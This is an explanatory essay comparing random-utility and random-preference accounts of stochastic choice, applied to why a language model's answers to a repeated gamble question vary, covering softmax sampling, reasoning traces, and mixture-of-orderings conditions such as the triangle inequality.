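# Random preference and random utility: two accounts of why a language model's choices vary

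## What are the two accounts of random choice?

Stochastic choice is the study of decisions that vary when the same question is repeated. Psychologists and economists developed it to study people, and researchers now apply it to language models. Suppose a researcher offers a language model either $40 for certain or a gamble that pays $100 with probability one half and otherwise nothing. The researcher asks 1,000 times, using the same words and a fresh conversation each time. The model takes the gamble 700 times and the $40 300 times.

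Choice theory has two explanations for the 300 times the language model chose $40 over the gamble. In the random utility account, the model has one fixed valuation that favors the gamble, but random noise makes it choose wrongly 30% of the time. In the random preference account, the model has no single valuation. A complete set of preferences is drawn afresh for each question, and 30% of the time $40 is the better deal according to that set.

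People are inconsistent in much the same way. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, note that experiments going back more than fifty years often find subjects switching on 15% to 30% of repeated choices between the same two gambles. (A chooser with a steady 70% leaning would switch on 42% of repeats, so the example is on the noisy side.)

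### Lotteries, orderings and expected utility

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The $40 is also a lottery, with one outcome that has probability one. A preference ordering ranks all the options in a set from best to worst, possibly with ties. The ranking must be consistent, meaning that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. A valuation assigns each option a number V, with higher numbers for better options.

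Expected utility is the standard rule for valuing lotteries. It starts from a utility u(x) for each amount of money x and weights the utilities by their probabilities:

V(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

The curvature of u determines the attitude to risk. If u(x) = xʳ, a lower r means more caution. With r = 1, utility equals money, so the gamble is worth 50, the sure payment is worth 40, and the gamble is preferred. With r = 0.5, utility is the square root of money, so the gamble is worth 5, the sure payment is worth about 6.3, and the sure $40 is preferred. The preference switches at r ≈ 0.76. Both values of r are consistent with expected utility theory, which requires only that some such function governs the choice.

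For any given u, though, expected utility gives the same answer every time (ties aside), so it cannot produce a 70/30 split without an added random component. Economists call the deterministic part the core theory and the added randomness the stochastic specification, terms that Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, takes from the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden. Together they predict a choice probability, p(A,B), which is the chance that a chooser picks A from a menu of A and B. In the example, p(gamble, $40) is about 0.7, with a sampling error of one or two percentage points.

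### One valuation plus an error

In the noise model the chooser has a single valuation V, and each comparison picks up a random error ε. The chooser takes A when

V(A) − V(B) + ε > 0.

The error ε is drawn anew on every occasion and averages zero. If its distribution is symmetric, with cumulative distribution function F, then p(A,B) = F(V(A) − V(B)). This probability is one half when the two values are equal and approaches one as V(A) − V(B) grows. In a well-known 1994 version that Braga describes, John Hey and Chris Orme assumed that ε is normally distributed. Loomes and colleagues give each option its own error, so that A is chosen when V(A) + ε_A exceeds V(B) + ε_B. For a single pair the two forms are equivalent, because ε is the difference between the two errors.

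If r = 1, the gamble leads by 50 − 40 = 10. A normal error with a standard deviation of about 19 would reverse that lead 30% of the time, so the model would choose the gamble 70% of the time. A lead of 20 with a standard deviation of about 38 would give the same result. The data determine only the ratio of the lead to the noise, here about 0.52. To learn more than the ratio, a researcher has to assume something about the size of the error.

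Researchers usually assume that the error has the same variance everywhere, but they don't have to. Loomes and colleagues list versions in which the variance depends on how complicated the lotteries are, and others that cut off the tails of the distribution. In people, the error might come from misunderstanding the task, inattention or a slip in processing complex information. For language models, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) attributes the error to the random sampling of the next word, which it represents as a fixed score plus an independent error.

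### A whole ordering, drawn afresh

The random-preference model has no error term. The chooser has a collection of preference orderings, with a probability attached to each. Every decision begins with a random draw of one ordering from the collection, and the chooser then takes whatever that ordering ranks highest. If f is the probability measure over orderings, then in Braga's statement of the theory

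p(A,B) = f(orderings with A above B) + ½ f(orderings with A and B tied).

When the core theory is expected utility, drawing an ordering amounts to drawing a utility function, or the parameters that define one. The example has one parameter, r. A richer theory might have several, such as an attitude to risk, a rate of impatience and a distaste for losses, and a single draw would set them all. Loomes and colleagues describe a person as moving through a range of states of mind, more optimistic at one moment and more cautious at another, each with its own slightly different preference function.

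This model can also fit the 70% easily. For example, r could be 1 in 70% of choices and 0.5 in the other 30%, or it could be uniform between 0.5 and 1.35, which gives very nearly the same figure. Any distribution with 70% of its weight above 0.76 will fit, and a thousand more answers to this one question would not narrow it down further. They also would not help us choose between this model and the noise model, since both can match 70%, or any other figure, exactly.

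In the random preference account, every ordering in the collection must be one that the core theory permits. If the core theory is expected utility, each choice maximises expected utility for some utility function u, and only the choice of u is random. The noise model is less restrictive because it adds error after the options are valued, which can result in a choice that doesn't maximise expected utility for any reasonable u.

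A second difference between the accounts appears when a menu has three or more options. Under random preference, one draw settles the choice from a menu of any size, because an ordering always has a top option. Hey and Orme attach the error to a pair of options. Braga points out that choosing from a larger menu pair by pair can then produce a cycle, in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Adding a separate error to each option's utility and choosing the option with the highest total avoids such cycles.

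*Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes preference heterogeneity, which is variation between agents, from random preferences, which lead the same agent to choose differently in the same problem. If 70% of shoppers buy coffee and 30% buy tea, the split may be due to heterogeneity alone, with every shopper choosing consistently. The thousand answers in the example all come from one language model with one prompt, so we need to explain variation within a single agent.

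### Three stages, and the tremble

In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice* (2002), Loomes, Peter Moffatt and Sugden divide a decision into three stages. The chooser selects preferences, uses them to calculate the value of each option, then acts on the result. Randomness in selecting preferences gives the random-preference model. Randomness in the calculation gives the noise model. Randomness in the action gives a tremble, which is a small, constant chance that the chooser picks at random regardless of their preferences. The stages classify kinds of randomness and need not match separate steps in a brain or in a language model's computation.

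If ω is the chance of a tremble and q is the probability of choosing A without one, then

p(A,B) = (1 − ω)q + ω/2.

A tremble could be a lapse of concentration or a misread question. David Harless and Colin Camerer published a similar error model in 1994, in which the chooser takes the less preferred option with a probability that is the same for every person and every task. Trembles alone explain the example poorly. If the language model always preferred the gamble, it would have to answer at random 60% of the time to choose the gamble 70% of the time, and it would have to do the same on every other question, including very easy ones. Adding a tremble to one of the other models does little harm and sometimes helps a lot. With ω at 2%, the share of orderings favouring the gamble only has to rise from 70% to 70.4%.

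Combining random preference with trembles seems to work for people. Braga reports that when Loomes and Sugden tested the three kinds of randomness one at a time in 1998, none matched the data, but random preference with a constant error added looked compatible with it. The 2002 analysis of the same data found that random preference plus trembles fit best, followed by noise plus trembles, then noise alone. This is one experiment with human subjects, and it gives no reason to presume the same of language models, but it is a reason to treat the tremble as an addition that either account can use.

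### Where the two accounts came from

The noise model is the older account. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out its main idea in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which deals with observers comparing things like handwriting specimens, weights or shades of grey. Thurstone supposed that each specimen sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer, and left open whether to call it psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. The process varies from one occasion to the next, so a specimen that usually seems better will sometimes seem worse. *Three Psychophysical Laws*, a companion paper by Thurstone, adds that the law needs no objective standard of correctness, because it uses proportions of similar judgments rather than correct ones. The method can therefore be applied to values as well as weights, including choices with no right answer, such as one between $40 and a gamble.

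Economists were slower to take an interest. Lenfant (2018), in *Probabilising the consumer*, finds the first probabilistic treatment of a consumer's preferences in a 1936 paper by Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, who defined p(x,y) over repeated choices and borrowed the psychologists' notion of a least perceptible difference. Hardly anyone mentioned the paper before 1950. In the 1950s the economist Jacob Marschak began working seriously on the problem. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response* (printed in 1960), treated the ordering of options as random, so the probability of choosing an option is the total probability of the orderings that put it first.

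Becker, DeGroot and Marschak (1963) then introduced expected utility into models of random choice in *Stochastic Models of Choice Behavior*. Loomes and colleagues credit that paper with the random-preference approach, and Braga also traces the expected-utility version of Hey and Orme's noise model to it, so for choices between lotteries, both accounts come from the same paper. Applied work mostly used the noise model, partly because Daniel McFadden developed a convenient form of it, the multinomial logit, in the 1970s.

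Loomes and Sugden (1995) revived the random-preference model in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*. Two error models had appeared the year before, one by Hey and Orme and the other by Harless and Camerer. Loomes and Sugden offered a third approach, extending random preference to core theories other than expected utility. They also showed that one core theory can generate very different hypotheses depending on the randomness added to it, so an experiment that seems to refute expected utility may have refuted only the assumptions about error.

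### Two meanings of "random utility"

The literature uses "random utility" in two senses. In the narrow sense, it means the noise model, in which random shocks are added to one underlying utility. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024) and *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester) both use the term this way. The rival account is then called the "random parameter model". Buchanan and Foster's "random utility representation" of a language model also uses the narrow sense, with independent errors around a fixed index.

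In the wide sense, a random utility model is any model in which the utilities are random and have some joint distribution. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) defines random utility as a probability measure over strict orderings, which is Block and Marschak's idea. Gul and Pesendorfer's *Random expected utility* (2006) defines a "random utility function" as a probability measure over expected-utility functions. This is the random-preference model with expected utility as its core, but other authors use the name "random utility" for the competing model.

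The wide sense of "random utility" covers most of the narrow one. Adding a randomly drawn error to each option's value produces a ranking, so independent noise is one way of generating random orderings. Over a finite set without ties, every random utility model in the wide sense is equivalent to a mixture of orderings. A finding that "random utility" describes some set of choices may therefore support either account. The accounts differ in their further structure, since the noise model assumes a common scale with errors around it, while the random-preference model allows only orderings that the core theory permits.

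### What the 70% would mean

On the noise model, the rate of choosing the gamble measures the strength of the preference relative to the noise. A rate of 70% indicates that the gamble is better by a modest margin, and 95% would indicate a larger one. On the random-preference model, 70% is the share of orderings that favour the gamble. It doesn't measure margins, because each of those orderings might favour the gamble slightly or enormously.

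The two accounts support different inferences about choices nobody has observed. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, in *Time will tell* (2018), show that if errors follow a common distribution around one scale, then an option x that beats z more often than y does must be at least as good as y, even if nobody ever offers x against y. This inference can fail if preferences are random. Suppose 60% of draws rank the options y, x, z from best to worst, 10% rank them x, z, y, and 30% rank them z, y, x. Then x beats z 70% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, yet y beats x 90% of the time.

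Someone who lets a language model manage their savings might ask it the same question many times and take the majority answer. This is a good way to recover the language model's real preference if the noise model is true and the errors are symmetric. But if the random-preference model is true, the majority vote discards a set of preferences that was just as real as the winning one and only came up less often.

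## Does sampling from a softmax settle which account is true of a language model?

Sampling from a softmax doesn't establish that the noise model is true of language models. Nobody can observe the random step in a person's choice, but in a language model that step is a known piece of software, and its formula looks just like the noise model. However, the same formula fits any set of choice probabilities from a single prompt, including those that a mixture of orderings would produce.

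### From prompt to probability

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Before each new token, the network processes all the text so far and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities. If u_i is the logit of token i, then

P(i) = exp(u_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(u_j/τ),

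where τ is the temperature, a setting that spreads or sharpens the probabilities. The software draws one token with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

Suppose the language model from the earlier example must answer with a single token, "A" for the gamble or "B" for the $40, and every other token has a negligible probability. At a given temperature τ, the probability of choosing A then depends only on the gap between the two logits. With τ = 1 and logits of 2.00 for A and 1.15 for B, the gap is 0.85 and p(A,B) = 1/(1 + e^−0.85), or about 0.70.

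The network computes the same logits each time it is given the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences, so the variation in the thousand answers comes from the final random draw from the softmax.

### Softmax as a noise model

Buchanan and Foster prove that softmax sampling is equivalent to adding independent noise to the logits and taking the largest total. Each token's total is

U_i = u_i + τε_i,

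where the errors ε_i come independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail and the cumulative distribution function exp(−exp(−ε)). The chance that a token has the largest total is exactly its softmax probability. The logits play the part of the fixed valuation, and the temperature sets the size of the error.

In the example, errors of −0.3 for A and 0.9 for B would give totals of 1.70 and 2.05, so the model would answer B. Errors reverse A's lead in 30% of draws.

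Alarm clocks help explain why. If ε has a Gumbel distribution, then e^−ε has an exponential distribution, which describes the wait for an alarm that, until it rings, is equally likely to ring at any moment. If token i's alarm has rate exp(u_i/τ), the token with the largest total is the one whose alarm rings first. This holds for a vocabulary of any size. At τ = 1 the rate for A is e^0.85 ≈ 2.33 times the rate for B, so A's alarm rings first with probability 2.33/3.33, which is 0.70 again.

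Some software does sample this way. *FlashSampling* (2026), which traces the result to work by Gumbel in 1954, adds the errors and keeps the largest total without computing the softmax. Other software draws from the softmax probabilities directly. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) points out that the first method has a practical advantage, because an experimenter can store the errors and replay them on a changed prompt. Both methods give the same distribution of answers, and switching between them does not change what the language model prefers. The Gumbel errors correctly describe the draw, but they are not evidence about where the 70% came from.

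### Any probabilities will fit

A softmax can also produce any list of positive probabilities. If each option's logit is the logarithm of its probability, a softmax at temperature 1 returns the list. Economists call this the universal logit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, trace it to work by McFadden and colleagues in 1977 and explain that it can approximate any choice probabilities because it lets an option's utility depend on the whole menu. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) gives it the same Gumbel form as above. The ordinary multinomial logit is more restrictive only because it assumes that an option keeps the same utility whatever the other options are.

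Suppose a language model chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time, each in a separate prompt. Each choice on its own can be represented exactly by utilities with Gumbel noise and a utility gap of 0.85. But no single set of utilities can produce all three, because the gaps between A and B, B and C, and C and A would have to sum to zero, and these sum to 2.55. A mixture of orderings can't produce these choices either. Any one ordering agrees with at most two of the three preferences, so the three probabilities could sum to at most 2, and here they sum to 2.1. A model can therefore sample from a softmax on every prompt even when neither account is true of its choices across prompts.

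Buchanan and Foster recognise this limit. They note that the ranking within a single prompt must be transitive because logits are numbers, so the test is whether rankings from separate prompts are consistent with each other. To derive preferences from logits, they assume that logits are rescaled utilities, with the same scale in every prompt. Their noise model gets its content from this assumption and the requirement that utilities stay the same across prompts, neither of which follows from the softmax.

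### A crowd inside the logits

Language models first learn by predicting text that many people wrote. Imagine that, without hesitation, 70% of those authors would take the gamble and 30% would take the $40, and that the prompt gives no hint of who is writing. The best prediction is 70% for A, the gamble, so a network that learns it will produce a logit gap of ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A network that imitates one author who mildly prefers the gamble, and picks it 70% of the time, will produce the same gap.

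In general, if a share w_k of authors belongs to type k, and type k picks A with probability P_k(A), the network has to output

P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + w₂P₂(A) + …

A language model can compute this sum internally and output only its logarithm. The logits then encode a mixture of orderings, and the sampler's "noise" selects an author.

The two networks may come apart on other prompts. Suppose the crowd consists of the two types from the earlier example, 70% with r = 1 and 30% with r = 0.5. If the sure payment drops from $40 to $30, nobody changes sides, because the cautious type prefers any sure amount above $25. The gap stays at 0.85. In a noise model with r = 1 and a constant scale, the same change doubles the gamble's lead from 10 to 20, so the gap doubles and the choice probability rises to 84%. (This particular contrast is fragile. A crowd with many values of r would also shift gradually.)

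Researchers have not settled whether real networks do this, but some rule it out in advance. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimates a language model's preferences from its choices in travel-style dilemmas, and rejects a mixed logit, which lets utilities vary across individuals, because it studies one language model and not a population. This seems too quick, because a single network that learned from a population may have more than one set of preferences. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) goes further and describes a dialogue agent as maintaining a set of possible characters without committing to any one of them, although it does not suggest that the network represents those characters explicitly.

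### Why temperature doesn't help

In a one-token answer, the temperature τ only divides the logit gap between the options, so lowering it can't reveal whether there is a single valuation beneath the noise. With a gap of 0.85, the model picks the favored of two options 60% of the time at τ = 2, 70% at τ = 1 and 84% at τ = 0.5. These figures are the same whether the gap came from one mild preference or from a crowd that split 70 to 30.

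As the temperature approaches zero, the model takes the gamble every time. It no longer gives the cautious answer that it gave 30% of the time at the higher temperature, but the logits still reflect that 30%. Perfect consistency at temperature zero is therefore no evidence that the model has a single valuation.

Buchanan and Foster argue that varying the temperature adds no information for estimating preferences, because it only rescales the index. Varying it could still serve as a check on the method, since the estimated risk aversion should stay the same while the scale changes. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* keeps a random error in its model even at temperature zero. That error represents unobserved variation from one dilemma to the next, which does not come from the sampler.

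### When the model reasons first

So far the answer has been the only token that matters. A language model that writes a reasoning trace first makes hundreds or thousands of random draws before it answers, and each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next. The choice probability is then an average over traces:

P(A) = Σ P(trace) × P(A | trace).

This is a mixture whose components are written out as text. One trace might begin by calculating that the gamble is worth $50 on average, and another by noting that the $40 is certain. If the opening settles the answer, and 70% of openings are of the first kind, the model again chooses the gamble 70% of the time, even though the final token is close to certain in every run.

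Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, found many such turning points in GPT-3.5, a model now several years old. They took one response, replaced each token in turn with other likely tokens, and sampled new endings from there. On one film question, the correct actress was the most likely answer until the 34th token, after which the probability shifted sharply to a different actress. They also note that the last few tokens of a response are nearly deterministic given the earlier ones, so the logits of the final answer can hide most of the uncertainty.

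The start of a trace seems to matter most. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models an almost complete solution to a competition maths problem as their first step, containing either the right number or a slightly wrong one. The wrong number cut the accuracy of a small DeepSeek-R1 model from 94.8% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-8B from 71.4% to 37.0%. Both models could keep reasoning and correct the error, but often didn't. Maths problems have right answers, so a bad start is a mistake rather than a preference, but a model answering a preference question could get stuck on its opening in the same way.

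Other evidence suggests that the decision comes before the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two reasoning models to predict whether they would call a software tool. Before the models had generated any reasoning, the classifier scored above 0.9 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the models often switched and wrote reasoning that justified the switch. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) likewise finds that models that answer wrongly without reasoning often give the same wrong answer after full reasoning. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), for the first three quarters of the trace, a similar classifier did little better than one that used only the text, and it became accurate only at the very end.

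These results show that how much the trace can change an answer depends on the task, but they can't explain why the same prompt gets different answers. Before the first token is sampled, the activations are the same in all thousand runs, so no classifier could use them to distinguish the 700 runs that will end in the gamble from the 300 that won't. If the language model draws an ordering, it must do so through the tokens it samples.

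When a model reasons before answering, lowering the temperature can also reverse its majority choice. Suppose that at temperature 1, 40% of traces open with a line that leads to the gamble, and two other openings, at 30% each, lead to the $40. The model then takes the $40 in 60% of samples. Near temperature zero, it almost always uses the most likely opening and so takes the gamble. If the model answered immediately, with one token per option, lowering the temperature could only make the more likely option more likely, so a reversal like this would show that some of the randomness enters before the answer.

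It would not show that the random-preference model is true, because that model needs each opening to bring a complete ordering that would also govern the answers to other questions. A trace can just as easily contain an arithmetic slip, which is noise in the calculation. Reasoning may also change the one-token preference. In a small check by Buchanan and Foster, estimated risk aversion rose in two models and fell in two when the four were allowed to explain themselves first.

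### One draw per conversation, or one per question

If a language model does draw an ordering, it could draw once per conversation or once per question. Suppose the same two types are offered the gamble against $40 and then against $30. The r = 1 type takes the gamble both times, and the r = 0.5 type takes the sure money both times. With one draw per conversation, 70% of conversations contain two gambles, 30% contain two sure payments, and none contain one of each. With an independent draw for each question, the figures are 49%, 9% and 42%.

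This difference disappears if the researcher asks each question in a fresh conversation, as Buchanan and Foster did. Each answer then gets its own draw under either version, and the language model chooses the gamble 70% of the time on both questions. Separately sampled answers can still test the random-preference model, since both versions restrict choice probabilities in the same way, but they can't show how long an ordering lasts.

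It is also doubtful that a language model could hold an ordering through a whole conversation without expressing it in the text. Two conversations with identical text so far produce the same activations, so the ordering can differ between them only if the text does. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start, but a language model produces one only when the player gives up, and regenerating that last reply may produce a different object that fits all the previous answers.

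Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned a similar game into a test in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate runs whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times each. If a model settles on one number per run and answers honestly, the ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1. A model that always thought of 7 would pass. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was 0.05 or less, which means these models answered "no" almost every time. Only three models came within 0.2 of 1. One of them, a version of GPT-4o, had a sum of 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

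A preference differs somewhat from a secret number, because training may give a language model a stable leaning towards caution, while nothing in particular favours one number over another. The exception is apparently 7, which most of the models that said "yes" favoured. An ordering can also last if the language model writes it down, for instance by explaining in its first answer that it dislikes risk. Later answers may then agree with the first only because the model is staying consistent with what it has already written, even if the first answer was a fluke. A researcher who asks a hundred questions in one conversation may therefore get a hundred answers that all depend on a single draw.

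## When do the two accounts predict the same choices?

A mixture of orderings can reproduce any choices that independent noise produces, as long as the mixture may include any ordering. But some mixtures produce choices that no fixed valuation with independent errors can match. So if a researcher knows only the options' names, any choices that count against random preference also count against the noise model, while some choices count against only the noise model.

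### Every draw of errors ranks the options

Suppose a chooser values three options x, y and z at 2, 1 and 0, and adds an independent Gumbel error to each, which is equivalent to a softmax at temperature 1. If the errors on one occasion are −0.4, 0.9 and 0.2, the totals are 1.6, 1.9 and 0.2, and the chooser behaves like someone who ranks y first, x second and z third. Over many draws, the six orderings occur with these frequencies: xyz 48.6%, yxz 21.6%, xzy 17.9%, zxy 6.6%, yzx 2.9% and zyx 2.4%.

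Someone who drew a whole ordering with those frequencies and took the highest-ranked option on the menu would choose each option with the same probability, whatever the menu. For example, x ranks above y in xyz, xzy and zxy, which together have a probability of 73.1%. The softmax formula gives the same figure for a gap of 1.

Adding a tremble doesn't change this. Picking at random from a menu is the same as drawing one of the six orderings with equal probability, so noise plus a 2% tremble is still a mixture of orderings, with 2% of its weight spread evenly over all six.

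### What a mixture requires of pairs

A mixture of orderings can't produce every pattern of pairwise choices. It must satisfy the triangle inequality,

p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1,

for any three options. No single ordering agrees with all three preferences in a cycle, so p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) can't exceed 2. The triangle inequality is the same limit with p(C,A) written as 1 − p(A,C).

The limit also applies to the reverse cycle, so the sum must lie between 1 and 2. The earlier 70% cycle has a sum of 2.1, slightly above the upper limit.

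Three options make three pairs, so a chooser's three choice probabilities can be plotted as a point in a cube. At each of the cube's eight corners, every choice is certain. Six corners are the possible orderings of the options, and the other two are the cycles, A over B over C over A and its reverse. Every mixture of orderings is a weighted average of the six ordering corners. The triangle inequalities cut off the two cyclic corners but leave two thirds of the cube's volume, so a chooser could fairly easily satisfy them by accident.

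Mathematicians call this solid, and its counterpart for any number of options, the linear ordering polytope. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that the triangle inequalities describe the polytope completely for up to five options, but that larger sets need further conditions.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) gives a six-option example that satisfies every triangle inequality but isn't a mixture of orderings. Option 1 always beats 3 and 6, option 2 always beats 3 and 5, and option 4 always beats 5 and 6. An ordering that puts 3 above 4 must then contain the sequence 2, 3, 4, 6, so it can't put 6 above 2. For similar reasons it can't put 5 above 1, and no ordering can put both 6 above 2 and 5 above 1. Any ordering therefore contains at most one of these three rankings, so in a mixture their probabilities can sum to at most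 1. In one version of the example, the probabilities are about 0.53, 0.4 and 0.4, which sum to 1.33.

A complete list of such conditions may never be practical, because a closely related ranking problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a fast method for solving it in general (*Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, 2017). *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) describes even the conditions with the simplest coefficients (−1, 0 and 1) as out of reach. A researcher with a modest number of options doesn't need the list, because a computer can search directly for weights on the possible orderings (5,040 for seven options) that reproduce the observed probabilities.

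### One noisy scale always satisfies the triangle inequality

In the simplest noise model, p(A,B) depends only on the gap V(A) − V(B) and rises with it. Ryan (2017), in *Random Binary Choices that Satisfy Stochastic Betweenness*, calls this a Fechner model. If A is worth more than B and B more than C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. A must therefore beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C, a property called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0 and the errors are Gumbel, A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time each, while A beats C 88% of the time.

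Strong stochastic transitivity implies the triangle inequality, and the proof is short. Take any three options. Strong stochastic transitivity rules out majority cycles, so we can label the options x, y and z in such a way that a = p(x,y), b = p(y,z) and c = p(x,z) are all at least one half. The sum around the circle is then

p(x,y) + p(y,z) + p(z,x) = a + b + 1 − c.

Because c is at least as large as both a and b, a + b − c is at most the smaller of a and b, which is at most 1. It is also at least 0, because a + b is at least 1 and c is at most 1. The sum a + b + (1 − c) is therefore between 1 and 2, so every triangle inequality among the three options holds.

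With up to five options, pairwise choices fit some mixture whenever they satisfy the triangle inequalities, so any pairwise choices that fit one noisy scale also fit some mixture. Such data can therefore rule out one noisy scale without ruling out a mixture, but they can't do the reverse. The proof covers even noise models like Hey and Orme's, which attach the error to a pair of options. With six or more options, the proof no longer covers those models, but a model that attaches noise to each option separately is still a mixture by construction.

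Strong stochastic transitivity is much stricter than the triangle inequality. It holds in only a quarter of the cube, while the triangle inequality holds in two thirds. If a chooser satisfies strong stochastic transitivity across many triples, that is real evidence of something like a common scale, although a mixture could also satisfy it.

### A majority cycle made of transitive orderings

Suppose a chooser draws the ordering xyz 40% of the time, zxy 30% of the time and yzx 30% of the time. Then x is above y in xyz and zxy, so p(x,y) = 0.7. y is above z in xyz and yzx, so p(y,z) = 0.7. But x is above z only in xyz, so p(x,z) = 0.4.

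The majority choices therefore form a cycle, with x beating y, y beating z, and z beating x 60% of the time, but the chooser followed a transitive ordering on every occasion. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with one chooser's successive orderings in place of the voters' orderings. He and Natenzon's version gives the three orderings equal weight, so each option beats the next one in the cycle two thirds of the time.

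A single noisy scale can't produce these choices, because the higher-valued option in each pair would always be chosen more than half the time. The mixture satisfies the triangle inequality, but 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.4 equals 1, the largest value the inequality allows. If z beat x more than 60% of the time, with the other two rates unchanged, no mixture could produce the choices.

The chooser here does not have circular preferences, though someone who saw only the majority choices might conclude that it does. This mistake is easy to make because many tests of transitivity use only majorities. They check for weak stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least half the time if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time.

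Weak stochastic transitivity can also hold when no mixture of orderings could produce the choices. In an example from Wasson and colleagues, x always beats y and y always beats z, but x beats z only half the time, which is enough to satisfy the weak rule. Every ordering in a mixture would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z, so p(x,z) would be 1. These choices don't fit one noisy scale either.

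### One ranking with unequal noise

A failure of strong stochastic transitivity doesn't refute every noise model, because some options may be harder to value than others. Let x, y and z have average values of 2, 1 and 0, with normal errors whose standard deviations are 0.1, 0.1 and 10. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, and its variance is the sum of theirs. The choice probabilities are then

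p(x,y) = Φ(1/0.14) ≈ 1.00, p(y,z) = Φ(1/10) ≈ 0.54, p(x,z) = Φ(2/10) ≈ 0.58,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(x,z) to be about 1.00, and 0.58 is nowhere near. But the chooser has a single ranking, with x best and z worst, and simply has a very poor idea of what z is worth.

He and Natenzon describe a broad class of models that allow for this. In their formula,

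p(A,B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A,B)),

the utility gap is divided by a distance d that measures how different the two options are. Very different options are hard to compare, and their choice probabilities move towards one half. The class includes normal errors of unequal size, and also normal errors that are correlated across options. He and Natenzon prove that its pairwise choices are exactly those that satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C more often than the smaller of the two probabilities, or all three are equal. In the example, 0.58 is above 0.54.

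A story attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage shows why strong stochastic transitivity is too strict. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The child still can't decide when a bell is added to the bicycle, although they would always choose the bicycle with the bell over the same bicycle without it. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the child would have to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony every time.

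The same pattern appears even in tasks that have one correct ranking. He and Natenzon describe a 1969 study by Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo, in which prison inmates picked the larger of two rectangles. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and when these were paired, the inmates chose each half the time. They chose a third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. The inmates were all judging area, so we don't need to suppose that they had several orderings in mind.

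A majority cycle is stronger evidence against the noise model because normal errors cannot produce one, even if their variances differ. But independent errors with other distributions can, as three dice show. The first die has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the second has 1, 6 and 8, and the third has 3, 5 and 7, with each number on two faces. All three average 5, but the first beats the second five times in nine, and the second beats the third and the third beats the first just as often. A cycle therefore rules out independent noise only if the researcher is willing to assume that the errors are reasonably symmetric.

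### What larger menus add

Menus of three or more options allow further tests. The best known is regularity, which requires that adding an option to a menu never raise the probability of choosing one already there. Any mixture of orderings satisfies regularity, because an ordering that ranks x at the top of a large menu also ranks x at the top of any smaller menu drawn from it that includes x. Choices made with independent noise satisfy it too, so a violation counts against both accounts.

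People sometimes violate regularity. *On the Multiplicative Inequality* (McCausland and Marley, 2024) mentions the asymmetric dominance effect, which marketing researchers documented in 1982. A shopper choosing between a cheap camera and a good one may become more likely to buy the good one when the shop adds a third camera that costs the same as the good one but is slightly worse. No fixed set of orderings, drawn with the same frequencies each time, can explain this.

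The Block–Marschak conditions go further and say exactly when a mixture exists. Write P(x; A) for the probability of choosing x from menu A. For each option x and each menu A that contains it, compute

q(x,A) = Σ (−1)^(|B|−|A|) P(x; B),

where the sum runs over every menu B that includes all of A, and |A| is the number of options in A. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that a mixture of orderings reproduces the choices from all menus if and only if none of these numbers is negative. Turansick (2021), in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*, explains what they measure: q(x,A) is the probability of drawing an ordering that ranks x first within A but below everything outside A.

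The earlier mixture of xyz, zxy and yzx illustrates the formula with three options. The chooser takes x from the full menu 40% of the time and takes x over y 70% of the time. The 30% difference must come from zxy, and it matches the weight of zxy in the mixture. Likewise, the chooser takes x over z 40% of the time, the same as from the full menu, so yxz has zero weight. The probability that x comes last is 1 − 0.7 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.3, the weight of yzx. The conditions therefore amount to calculating how often certain kinds of ordering occur, and a negative result means that no mixture could have produced the choices.

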